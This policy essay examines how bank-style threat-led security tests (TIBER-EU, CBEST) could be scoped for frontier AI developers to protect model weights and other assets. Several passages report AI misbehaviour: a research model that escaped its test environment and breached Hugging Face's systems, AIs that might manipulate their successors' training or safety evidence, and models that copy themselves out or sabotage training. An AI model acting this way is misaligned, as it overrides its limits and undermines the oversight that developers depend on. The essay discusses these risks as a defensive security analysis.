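# Scoping threat-led security tests of frontier AI developers: critical functions, crown jewels and flags

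## Threat-led testing and the assets of a frontier AI developer

A threat-led penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems, modelled on intelligence about its real adversaries. Financial supervisors in Europe use such tests to find out whether a large bank, exchange or insurer could keep a capable attacker out, notice one who got in, and respond in time. Contracted professionals try to reach agreed objectives, known as flags, inside the organisation's most important systems. The staff who defend those systems do not know that the attack is a test.

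Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have assets that the same attackers want. These developers could borrow the banks' procedure, which starts from the functions a firm cannot do without and works down to the flags. But while everybody notices when a bank's payment system goes down, a thief can copy an AI model without interrupting any service. It is therefore unclear whether a procedure built around a firm's vital functions can find the right targets in a company whose worst loss might go unnoticed.

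### How the test works

In an ordinary penetration test, a security firm looks for technical flaws and bad settings, often in a single system examined in isolation. According to the European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), this leaves out the full course of a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. A penetration tester might report that a server runs outdated software, whereas a threat-led team has to reach that server from outside, perhaps by deceiving an employee, while the security staff go about their normal work. The threat-led test therefore covers whether people notice and react, as well as whether technical defences hold. The ECB treats it as a way to learn, with no pass or fail, and because tests are so expensive, they are normally three years apart.

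The Bank of England and other British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST for threat-led tests since 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* is the guide for firms that take part. The ECB followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), which it revised in January 2025 to include the requirements of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA requires the most important financial firms to undergo these tests. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the TIBER-EU method closely. The firms that must be tested include the largest banks, central counterparties (which stand between buyer and seller in financial trades) and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years. An authority can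 excuse a firm whose risks do not justify a test.

Five parties take part in an EU test. The control team is the few people at the firm who know about the test and manage it. They must be senior enough to hear about any alarm and to stop the test if it threatens real damage. The defenders, or blue team, are not told until the attack is over, because staff who expected a test would watch more closely than usual. A threat intelligence provider, always external, works out who would plausibly attack the firm and how. The testers, or red team, then carry out the attack. The financial authority assigns test managers, who follow every stage and, under TIBER-EU, can refuse to recognise a test that the firm does not run in the right spirit.

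The work has preparation, testing and closure phases. Preparation lasts up to six months from the authority's written notice. The control team uses this phase to write the scope specification document, which lists the critical functions, their supporting systems and the preliminary flags. Testing starts with intelligence work, which typically takes about four weeks. The control team's leader then picks at least three scenarios, or end-to-end attack stories. The attack that follows lasts at least twelve weeks. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up" from the control team, such as access to an internal network, so that they can still try the later steps. A flag captured this way shows that the inner defences failed, but not whether an outsider would have got that far. In the closure phase, the defenders learn what happened, both sides write reports and replay the attack, and the firm draws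 up a plan to fix what went wrong. CBEST divides the same work into four phases because the Bank of England counts the intelligence work as a separate phase.

### What an AI developer has to protect

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. It devoted *Securing AI Model Weights* to them because they condense all the data, improvements in method and computing that went into the model. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and would need to know the model's architecture,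 which the structure of the weights might reveal. The term "crown jewels" suits any asset whose loss or corruption would do the most damage, whether or not a service stops.

RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect model weights: training, research on large trained models, the company's internal use, the public interface through which customers reach the model, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

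A training cluster is the linked accelerators (chips built for AI calculations), storage and software on which a developer trains a model. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that the training process handles proprietary datasets, new designs and checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model, which can take months of computing to produce). An intruder there could steal any of these, tamper with what the model learns, or halt the training run.

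Inference serving means running a trained model to answer requests from customers or staff. It is the developer activity that looks most like a bank's payment service, because customers depend on it all day and notice an outage at once. The weights are also hard to guard during serving. Encryption can protect them on a disk or crossing a network, but in ordinary systems the machines have to decrypt them to use them.

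Another asset is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a design, and many more people need to know the design than need to read the full weights. RAND gave this as one reason for concentrating on weights, which it thought easier to secure. That is a sensible way to limit a study, but attackers may still target algorithmic secrets.

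It is hard to tell from outside how well developers guard these assets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. It also found that protection varies across the industry and may not hold against sophisticated attackers. However, RAND counts at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The absence of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because copying leaves the original in place and the victim may never find out.

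RAND also defined a scale for comparing defences, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. At SL5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for that level. RAND built its scale around the theft of model weights, so a high level does not guarantee protection against sabotage or an outage.

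### Two things called red teaming

"Red teaming" can mean attacking a model to learn what it can do, or attacking its developer to learn whether the developer can protect the model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes model red teaming, in which specialists act as adversaries and push a model to show its weaknesses and dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) covers a form that automates some of this work, in which one AI model writes probing inputs, the target model responds, and another model judges the responses. The output is a finding about the model's behaviour.

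A team that attacks the developer targets accounts, servers, buildings and people, and may never query the model. Reaching the weights does not show whether the model is dangerous. Refusing harmful requests does not make a model harder to steal, and a thief who has the weights could remove the safeguards.

The voluntary American framework of 2026 provides for tests of models. According to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, an executive order in June told federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls for safeguards on cybersecurity and insider threats, but these cover the evaluation process and don't include attempts to break into the developer to test its own defences.

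A test of a model's capabilities can accidentally become a test of the developer's containment. CADE also reports that an OpenAI research model, during an internal test of its hacking skills, exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the public internet and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned something useful about its containment, but such an accident is a poor substitute for a planned test with objectives and a control team.

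### Proposals to test AI developers this way

Researchers have published several proposals for testing AI developers by attacking them. No regime in force is known to do this with the intelligence work, secrecy and flags of a threat-led bank test, although one may exist. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that some developers already commission outside penetration tests voluntarily.

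Mitch and colleagues come closest to proposing a legal duty. They sketch a hypothetical American regime, which Congress would have to create, with a regulator inside the Department of Commerce. Companies that train the largest models (the illustrative threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations) would face periodic attacks by independent red teams. These could come from the National Security Agency or from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, both of which already offer free testing to defence contractors. The teams would target critical components of the model, its infrastructure and its dependencies, and the regulator would use the results to recommend improvements. A milder option in the same study would make the testing voluntary and widen developers' access to government penetration testing. The study does not settle how to choose the targets or whether the defenders would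 know about the attacks in advance, both of which the financial rules set out at length.

*AI Integrity* (2026) addresses the risk that somebody might corrupt a model, rather than steal it, by planting a backdoor or a hidden loyalty. It proposes that the US government fund periodic exercises in which expert teams try to corrupt models in these ways at frontier companies. It also notes that conventional red teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but typically know little about attacks on machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may lack the tradecraft of a state intelligence service. Under the EU rules for banks, testers should know the business of the firm they attack. For an AI developer, that would mean finding people with both sets of skills or building a mixed team.

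Gekker and colleagues want written specifications for top-tier red teaming of AI systems and their supporting infrastructure, and they say that such standards do not yet exist. The more than twenty experts they consulted ranked this second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, though it did not make their top ten for importance. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to frontier developers, and its staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. The authors disclose this, acknowledge that the red-teaming recommendation could expand Irregular's market, and had the paper independently reviewed with the disclosure attached. The ranking still warrants some skepticism. The claim about missing standards warrants less, because Mitch and colleagues had also found, a year earlier, that security standards for the industry were underdeveloped.

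RAND's benchmark for SL3 provides a rough specification to build on. It includes red teaming by an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and a brief to test insider threats. A bank's testers usually start with much less inside knowledge. The summary of the benchmark includes no supervising authority and no rule against telling the defenders about the test in advance, so a developer could follow it and still learn little about how its security staff would react to a real intrusion.

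TIBER-EU may be the nearest thing to a ready-made scheme. The ECB calls it sector-agnostic and mentions telecommunications and utilities as possible users, so a national authority could in principle offer it to an AI developer. EU tests also usually include systems that a bank has outsourced, so a bank that runs a critical function on a developer's model might bring the developer's serving systems into its own test. That test would follow the bank's needs, and testers would have little reason to target the model's weights. A developer that wanted its own test would have to rework the first step, identifying critical functions, because the EU defines a critical or important function by how its failure would affect a financial firm's results, services and legal obligations.

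## How a bank's critical functions become systems and flags

An EU test starts from DORA's definition of a critical or important function, which is one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. A function also qualifies if stopping it, or running it badly, would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence terms or with other financial services law. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) goes from this definition to the supporting systems, and then to the flags.

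Critical functions are defined by the effects of their failure, so a secret is not listed separately at the first step, when those functions are identified. It enters the scope later if a critical function needs the system that holds it and the control team sets a confidentiality flag on that system. Banks probably lose little from this approach, because most of the records a thief would want are in systems that also run accounts, payments or trading.

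### Choosing the functions

The control team begins by listing every critical or important function the firm has identified. Many firms can start from a business impact analysis, which assesses how the failure of each activity would affect the firm. The list stays fairly abstract. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers a maximum of ten functions adequate for one firm, so large firms may have to combine several activities under one heading.

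The firm then decides which functions go into the test. Article 9(7) of the European Commission's regulation gives seven criteria:

- how critical or important the function is, and how it could affect the financial sector and financial stability, both nationally and across the EU
- how much the firm's day-to-day operations depend on it
- its exchangeability, or roughly how easily something else could take its place
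- its connections with other functions
- its geographical location
- how far other firms in the sector depend on it
- any available threat intelligence about it

The regulation sets no weights or thresholds, so the bank has to use judgement. A settlement service that half the market relies on might be a stronger candidate than a profitable business line whose customers could quickly switch to a competitor. The regulation's preamble adds that a function's symbolic or political status should count as well as its economic importance. A bank could therefore include a function whose failure would cause more public alarm than financial loss.

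The firm must explain in writing why it included or left out each function. The ECB accepts that a large bank with many functions may be unable to test them all effectively at once, but the scope specification document must still list them all so that an authority can see what is missing from the test and challenge it. Without that list, a bank could quietly leave out its weakest systems. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme also addresses this risk by requiring testing companies to alert the regulator if they suspect a firm of manipulating the scope to exclude vulnerable or important systems.

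The ECB also allows a firm to add non-critical functions after consulting the test manager, as long as they don't get in the way of testing the critical ones. The firm can also add non-critical components, such as backup systems or the environments where developers try out software before release. These optional additions are the only way to test something valuable that no critical function needs. But the regulation defines flags as key objectives in systems that support critical or important functions, so on a literal reading, an objective in an added system would not be a flag.

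### From functions to systems

Most functions are too broad to attack directly, so the ECB has the control team break them into subfunctions, list the systems and services behind each one, and explain how each system supports the subfunction. The analysis should also cover people and business processes, because a payment might depend on the clerk who approves it as much as on the server that sends it.

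The firm states whether it has outsourced each system, and if so to whom, and in which jurisdictions it uses the system. A supplier may need to take part in the test, and the ECB recommends that firms include permission for testing in their supplier contracts. If a bank runs a function in several EU countries, the authorities in those countries may join the test or observe it.

One system often supports several functions. *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (DNB, 2026), the format that the Dutch central bank published in June 2026, includes blank tables in which "System 2" appears under three different functions. The ECB's blank tables have similar overlaps. Seeing the same system in many rows helps a control team identify where a single intrusion could do the most harm, but neither template has a column for recording this.

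The list of systems limits what testers can target but places few limits on how they get there. Under TIBER-EU, they can use any part of the firm's IT infrastructure as an entry point or a stepping stone to the listed systems. For example, they can start from an employee's laptop even if it doesn't support a critical function.

### Setting the flags

The control team should set at least one flag for each system in scope. The regulation requires a high-level description of each preliminary flag and of the security property at stake: confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability. Authenticity means that a message or record comes from its apparent source. The ECB's templates use only the other three properties, so a forged payment instruction would presumably count as a breach of integrity.

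The ECB's guidance includes a worked example for one critical function, interbank payments. It splits the function into payment services for major financial institutions and clearing house operations. The payment services are critical because large institutions need a steady flow of payments to have enough ready money to meet their obligations. If the flow stopped, a delay at one institution could cause a crisis at others. Clearing houses are critical because they settle transactions in an orderly way and reduce the risk that one side of a trade fails to pay.

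| Subfunction | Supporting system | Outside supplier | Property | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment services to major financial institutions | SWIFT network infrastructure | SWIFT | Availability | Show an ability to disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT infrastructure, so that transactions are late or fail |
| Payment services to major financial institutions | SWIFT gateway and web access | SWIFT | Integrity | Show theft of funds by changing the accounts receivable |
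| Clearing house operations | Clearing system A | None | No flag in the example | No flag in the example |
| Clearing house operations | Clearing system B | None | No flag in the example | No flag in the example |

SWIFT runs the network through which banks around the world send each other payment messages. The network infrastructure is listed because it carries those messages securely and in a standard format. The gateway is the bank's controlled entrance to the network, and web access lets staff manage transactions remotely. Each row also has a space for the code of the country where the bank uses the system.

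The same subfunction therefore produces two different objectives. Someone who wants to hurt the bank or the wider economy would attack the network infrastructure to stop payments. A thief would want payments to continue but go to the wrong account. A bank that tested only for outages would miss the theft, and good backups would be little help against a payment that went through with the wrong details.

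The availability flag is better drafted than the integrity flag. Testers have to show that they could disrupt the infrastructure, which they can do by proving that they control it, without stopping any payments. This matters on a live system, where the rules forbid them to interrupt a critical function on purpose. The integrity flag, to "demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the accounts receivable", doesn't specify whether any money has to move, whose account the testers can change, or who confirms the change. A tighter version might require them to change the destination of a dummy payment prepared by the control team, which would then check the altered record.

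A well-formed flag names a system, the function it supports, a security property, and what has to happen for the flag to count as reached. The ECB asks for all four. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Scope Specification* (2024), a template for a British scheme that complements CBEST, adds a description of the impact on the business. This is a sensible addition because the control team then has to explain why it would matter if the testers succeeded.

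The same template gives exfiltration (moving data out of the organisation), insertion and privilege escalation (gaining more powerful access rights) as examples of what might prove a compromise. Privilege escalation is the weakest evidence of the three. Testers with an administrator's rights could probably change a payment, but a separate check further on might still catch the change. Whoever writes the flag should specify before the attack whether gaining the rights is enough to reach it, because both the testers' report and the final summary have to list which flags the testers reached and which they did not.

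A flag is also more useful if it describes a result and leaves open the route testers take to reach it. The regulation treats that route separately, as the attack path, and its details belong in a later plan. If a flag named a weakness to exploit, a bank could fix that weakness and declare the problem solved while other ways in remained.

DNB calls flags "crown jewels". It uses the term more narrowly than RAND does, because a crown jewel in the Dutch format is whatever the control team finds inside a system that supports a critical function, at the last step of the cascade from functions to systems to flags.

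### Approval and later changes

The firm must submit a project charter and other initial information within three months of the authority's notification. The charter identifies any critical functions that depend on outside technology suppliers or that the firm operates in other EU countries. The scope specification document comes later and must reach the test managers by the end of the six-month preparation phase.

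The firm's management body, normally its board, has to approve the document. The authority then approves it if it is complete and would allow an "appropriate and effective" test. The ECB is the authority for the large banks it supervises directly. It adopted TIBER-EU for these tests in a guide of 21 November 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow reported in *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). In the Netherlands, DNB wants approval from the control team, a top executive and its own test team, and asks for wording that senior managers can follow. Clear wording matters because directors need to understand a flag to judge whether it represents the bank's worst loss.

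As part of approval, the control team holds a scoping meeting with the test manager, who must at least discuss the flags. The testers and the intelligence provider attend if the firm has already hired them. Otherwise, the people who know most about attacks may join after the firm has drafted its flags, which is a good reason to call those flags preliminary.

The ECB expects the control team to revise the flags as the intelligence provider reports, the testers draw up their plan, and the attack progresses. Suppose a bank set a flag in its main payment gateway, and the intelligence showed that a criminal group had recently robbed similar banks through a system for correcting failed payments. The control team could move the flag or add another. Once the authority has approved the testers' plan, the control team's leader and the test managers have to approve any change to the flags, target systems,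 scope or timetable. They may approve a change only if the plan remains complete and the test would still be effective. Without that condition, a firm could drop a flag when testers came close to it.

### From flags to scenarios

After the authority approves the scope, the intelligence provider proposes scenarios. These must portray different attackers using different methods and, together, target every critical function in scope.

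The control team's leader chooses at least three of these scenarios and must consider the provider's recommendation, the test managers' views, the testers' opinion of what is feasible, and the firm's size, complexity and risks. No more than one chosen scenario may rest on an imagined future threat instead of current intelligence. That exception could be useful when an attack has become plausible but nobody has yet seen it.

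Annex III of the regulation also requires the intelligence report to contain at least three end-to-end scenarios, based on the attackers who pose the most severe threats. At least one scenario must include a loss of availability, one a loss of data integrity and one a loss of confidentiality. Each can also involve other kinds of damage. For example, a criminal group might steal customer records and then lock the bank out of its own systems.

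In the interbank payments example, a state-backed group that wanted to cause disruption could pursue the availability flag in the SWIFT infrastructure, and a criminal gang could pursue the integrity flag in the gateway. Neither flag concerns confidentiality, so under this rule the bank would have to find a secret worth stealing, perhaps in another function, and build a third scenario around it. The rule thus leads testers to include some theft of information in every test, although the legal definition at the top of the cascade concerns only disruption. It does not require that information to be the firm's most valuable.

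After the authority approves the intelligence report, the testers turn the scenarios into a plan. For each scenario, they set out the attacker and its aims, the target functions and systems, the security properties, the flags, the expected path and any leg-ups the testers might need. The control team and the authority approve this plan before the attack begins.

### In scope but untested

A function can pass through all of these steps without being attacked. The proposed scenarios must cover every function in scope, but the selected ones need not. If a bank put ten functions in scope and chose three scenarios that each targeted one function, seven would go untested. The number is often likely to be smaller, since one scenario can target several functions and a bank can choose more than three scenarios. The ECB acknowledges that the functions testers actively target depend on the intelligence,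 the scenarios and the path of the attack.

There is a reasonable case for allowing it, because a bank will probably learn more from spending twelve weeks on three realistic attacks than from spreading the same time thinly over ten. But the list of functions in scope is then a poor guide to what the test covered, and someone who saw only that list could be far too confident.

The attestation, the document in which the authority confirms at the end that the firm carried out a proper test, deals with part of this problem. Annex VIII of the regulation requires it to list the functions in scope and, where relevant, to give information on any of these that the firm did not test. The templates in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) also have a place for functions that the firm had identified as critical but left out of scope. A completed attestation could therefore show that a bank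 had twelve critical functions, put eight in scope and tested five.

The attestation mainly proves that a test took place and followed the rules. It would not show the results for the five. Neither the regulation nor the ECB's templates require it to list flags, so its text could be the same whether testers reached every flag or none. The results go into the test summary report, which covers captured and uncaptured flags, the reasons for including or excluding functions, and any help that testers received. An outsider who wanted to judge a bank's security would need that summary, or at least a version without the sensitive details.

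### Important business services and compromise actions

CBEST, the British scheme, takes much the same approach but uses "important business services" in place of critical or important functions. These are services a firm provides to others whose disruption could threaten financial stability in the UK, the firm's soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders or the orderly running of markets, or cause intolerable harm to clients. The EU definition is wider in one respect, because it can include an internal activity with no direct customer if its failure would badly damage the firm's finances.

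A bigger difference is that in the EU the firm identifies its functions and the authority reviews the result, whereas under Britain's CBEST the regulator identifies the important business services and starts the scope document. The firm then proposes the key systems behind those services, using an assessment of the impact if they failed. The two sides then agree on "compromise actions", which describe what testers will try to do to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each system. Having the regulator go first makes it harder for a firm to leave out an awkward service, but it relies on the regulator knowing the business well enough to draw up the first list.

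STAR-FS, introduced in 2024 to bring this kind of testing to more firms, leaves more of the work to the firm. In the Bank of England's template, the firm lists its own services, and separate tables record the regulators' views if they have agreed to give them. An annex lists other systems that testers may attack on the way to the main targets. The EU also allows this, by letting testers use the whole IT infrastructure as a route.

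CBEST also uses the word "flags", but for the attackers' goals, which the intelligence provider works out later in the process. Testers then try to capture these flags. The Bank of England calls the connection between all these documents a "golden thread". Each step in the testers' plan has to map back to a scenario and to a system that supports an important business service, so that reviewers can see why each attack was worth making.

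British rules, as written, leave less room for untested services. The assessment should cover the processes and systems behind each service in scope from end to end, unless all parties agree otherwise. The testers must consider every agreed compromise action in their final plan, then prioritise the actions based on the intelligence. Because the rules require them only to consider each action, a low-priority one might never be attempted.

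### Where the tests find weaknesses

British regulators publish a summary of CBEST findings each year. These summaries are the best public evidence on whether the faults that testers find have much to do with the functions chosen with so much effort.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of firms including banks, insurers, asset managers and operators of financial market infrastructure. Testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Unpatched or badly configured systems gave testers openings, and some firms had encrypted stored data poorly. Passwords were weak, or staff kept them in spreadsheets and shared folders. Accounts had more access than their owners needed. Networks lacked internal barriers, including between development and live systems. Security teams missed early signs of intrusion and sometimes failed to detect data leaving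 the firm. Helpdesks did not always check who was asking for help.

Nearly all of these weaknesses are in shared infrastructure or organisation-wide habits. Identity management, which determines who can log in and what they can do, is the clearest example. A payments clerk, a trader and a database administrator may all log in through the same system, so a stolen administrator account can give an intruder access to several critical functions. Poor network barriers similarly let an intruder who gets into a minor system keep moving until they reach an important one.

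The pattern is also old. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* reported excessive access rights, weak passwords, missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and overly "flat" networks with few internal barriers. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* lists gaps in identity management and in the separation of corporate networks for the previous year. Carl Hunt, a director at the resilience consultancy Beyond Blue, told Rowe in *Bank of England on cyber defences* that many of the issues had endured for years. He also called CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and recommended more automated and internal testing alongside them. Hunt has an obvious interest in firms doing more of this work, but the three sets of findings support his claim that the issues have persisted.

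The summaries do not show that systems specific to one function are sound. They combine results from many firms, which favours problems that firms share. Firms also have to remove server names and other technical details from their reports before the regulator sees them. A serious flaw in one bank's settlement software would therefore be very unlikely to appear in the published version, even if testers had used it to capture their most important flag. One finding from 2024 does concern the critical systems more directly. Some firms protected them with only one form of authentication, such as a password.

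Another reason to expect shared weaknesses to dominate is that testers usually have to get in, obtain better access and move through the network before they can reach any flag. They may deal with the same login system in all three scenarios and the payment system in only one. The regulators also do not publish how many attempts failed or how many flags testers captured, so we can learn little from the 469 successes about how hard the firms were to break into.

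The findings suggest that a control team could choose functions imperfectly without ruining the test. Testers heading for the wrong system would still find the passwords in the spreadsheet, and fixing that would help protect the right system too. But they would miss the right system's own controls. For example, they would not learn whether the payment system has a separate check on changed account details, or whether anyone responds when that check raises an alarm. Testers will try to get past those controls only if someone sets a flag behind them.

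A control team could also list shared infrastructure. Nothing in the EU rules prevents a bank from naming its identity system as a supporting system for several functions and giving it its own flag. Control over who counts as an administrator would then be a test objective, owned and approved by a board member, rather than a step testers happened to take to reach another target.

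## Choosing the critical functions of an AI developer

The EU defines a critical function mainly by what happens when it stops, but a thief could copy a developer's best model without stopping anything. The next day, customers would still get answers, the training run would continue, and revenue would look the same. The financial damage might take months to appear, and the developer might never trace it to the theft.

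A control team that applied the bank rules literally would still identify some copies of the weights. It would list inference serving as a critical function because an outage would hurt customers and revenue. The serving machines hold the weights in memory, so the team could set a confidentiality flag on those machines. But it would probably miss the copies that no running service needs, such as a backup at a second site, last month's checkpoint or a finished model awaiting release. A thief has no reason to prefer the copy in use, and it would make sense to target the least protected one.

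The compliance part of the legal definition comes closer, because the wording the ECB quotes covers "defective" performance, and a function can be defective while it keeps running. If the definition referred to AI law instead of financial law, a developer with a legal duty to secure its models would have a critical function that failed on Tuesday night. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes such a duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply, and one of its commitments is adequate cybersecurity for models and their physical infrastructure.

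This only helps with assets that the law covers. The Code's security chapter has no objective for algorithmic secrets, so a developer that chose its critical functions based on its legal duties would have little reason to include them. The bank rules have a similar gap. The European Commission's regulation counts intellectual property as sensitive information that could harm a firm in the wrong hands, but it uses that category to keep secrets out of test reports, not to decide what the firm tests.

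### Starting from the assets

The obvious fix is to list the crown jewels first and then find the systems that hold them. RAND did this in 2024, and much of the AI security literature since has done the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It finds that the standards do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, and recommends that operators define these assets themselves.

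Checkpoints show what an asset list can add to a list of functions. The think tank points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovering a long training run and a portable copy of the model. Someone who started from functions would worry about losing the recovery tool, whereas someone who started from assets would see another copy that could be stolen. An asset list also includes the idle copies, and directors can easily understand the question of who could steal the model.

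But the list depends on who wrote it and why. RAND focused on model weights, partly because it thought they were easier to secure, and set aside integrity and availability while acknowledging that both matter. A control team that adopted the same focus would not test whether an intruder could alter a model.

The value of an asset can also change quickly. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as developers approach fully automated AI research, the economic value of the most advanced models will come increasingly from the research they do inside the company and less from serving customers. A list that ranked assets by current sales would therefore underrate an unreleased model that was already doing much of the research.

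Some serious losses also don't involve an obvious asset. An intruder might, without stealing anything, switch off the monitoring for dangerous misuse or change the results of a safety test so that a model passes. A control team could list the monitoring and the test results as assets too, but if it keeps doing this, the list will eventually include everything the company owns.

The EU definition of a flag would exclude an objective in an archive of old weights that no critical function needs, so a developer that wanted a purely asset-based test would also have to rewrite that definition.

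### Adding protective functions

The alternative keeps the bank procedure but adds functions whose purpose is protection. One such function, "custody of weights", could mean knowing everywhere the company holds model weights and keeping them secret and unaltered in all those places. This function can fail completely while every service runs normally. Central securities depositories, which the EU rules cover, are a loose precedent, because keeping accurate records of securities is a large part of the service they provide.

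Custody fits the ECB's template well. A control team could divide it into storing, moving, decrypting and deleting weights, then list the systems and people behind each of these. Samwald and colleagues provide much of the detail:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores model parameters (the weights)
- alerts when somebody copies parameters to a device the company does not manage
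- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only for legitimate use and only into memory that does not keep the data
- restricted physical access to the systems that host parameters, with regular inspections

Each item describes work that somebody can do badly, for example by leaving a copy out of the register or not reading the alerts. A simple list of assets would not include the register.

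The weakness of this approach is that a company can present anything as a critical function by putting "custody of" in front of it. The ECB's rule of thumb allows about ten functions, and a cautious company could fill the whole list this way. It is also hard to limit what custody includes, because nearly every security control supports it in some way. If the team listed all these controls, the scope would cover the whole company and give testers no direction.

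An adversary could also obtain part of the weights' value without copying them, through distillation, which means training an imitation on the original model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason, and RAND's study covers mimicry as well as theft. A developer would have to address this threat under the serving function.

Protective functions still seem the better starting point, provided that the developer checks them against an asset list. The control team would list the developer's functions, including a few protective ones, and separately trace each major asset to every place that holds it. If any of those places appeared under no function, the function list would be incomplete. To limit what counts as custody, the team could include only systems that hold the asset, can decrypt it or can grant access to it. This would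 exclude the email server, although testers could still pass through it. No existing rule requires this check, but it would involve little more than comparing two spreadsheets.

### Applying the seven bank criteria

After listing its functions, a developer has to decide which to test. The European Commission's seven criteria were written for finance, and some suit an AI company much better than others.

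Interconnection with other functions applies to AI developers almost as it does to banks. The same weights pass through training, evaluation and serving, so a failure in one can spread to the others. The Foundation for American Innovation highlights the management plane, the systems that control a cluster's machines, firmware and scheduling, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster. AI developers also have a connection that banks lack, between serving a model to staff and training later models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers the risk that AI systems used heavily inside a developer might manipulate how it trains their successors or the evidence it uses to judge their safety.

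Outsiders' dependence is also a criterion that applies to AI developers, but the bank version considers only other financial firms, and a developer's customers could be in any industry. Samwald and colleagues count the number of business users and end users among the sources of systemic risk. These customers need the service to stay up and the model to be the one that the developer tested. They could notice an outage themselves, but would find it much harder to tell that someone had altered the weights.

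For an AI developer, the criterion needs to be harm to the public or to national security instead of the effect on financial stability. The Code names four risks that could guide this judgement: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. How critical custody of a model is therefore depends on what the model can do. Bank tests are normally three years apart, and a developer may release several models in that time. The scope of a developer's test could cover any model above a stated level of capability, so that new models could be added without another round of approvals.

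Importance to day-to-day operations is of little use for choosing an AI developer's critical functions, because it would put the login system and the customer interface near the top and an archive of unreleased weights near the bottom. The criterion still helps in judging outages, but a developer should not use it to rank secrets.

Exchangeability is even more misleading, because a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and nothing to replace, so the loss looks trivial. It would make more sense to ask whether the firm could undo the damage. A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels stolen cards and issues new ones. RAND describes at least one leak of a leading model as irreversible.

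For a bank, geographical location helps determine which countries' authorities take part in the test. The criterion still applies to a developer, but mainly because it matters how many sites hold the asset and who can enter them. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each "weight enclave", an isolated zone for systems with direct access to the most sensitive models, to a single physical facility. A function that depends on five sites gives an attacker more choices than one that depends on a single site, which is a reason to test it.

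Threat intelligence is relevant to both kinds of company, but there is less of it about AI developers. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so a control team that relied on past cases might focus on ordinary fraud against customer accounts. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring developers that follow it to set a "Security Goal" naming the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders. If a developer says it can stop a disloyal engineer, it should test a function that such an engineer could reach.

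### What existing documents protect

A developer could start its asset list from the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which names four groups of critical assets. The first is "covered models", whose capabilities pass a threshold that the developer sets. The others are AI research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable, inputs that someone could use to poison or backdoor a model, and outputs that someone could use to imitate one. The draft's goal is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all four.

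The Code of Practice is narrower. Its security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of models, and its detailed measures include protection against models copying themselves out of the company or sabotaging training. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the law in other ways, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

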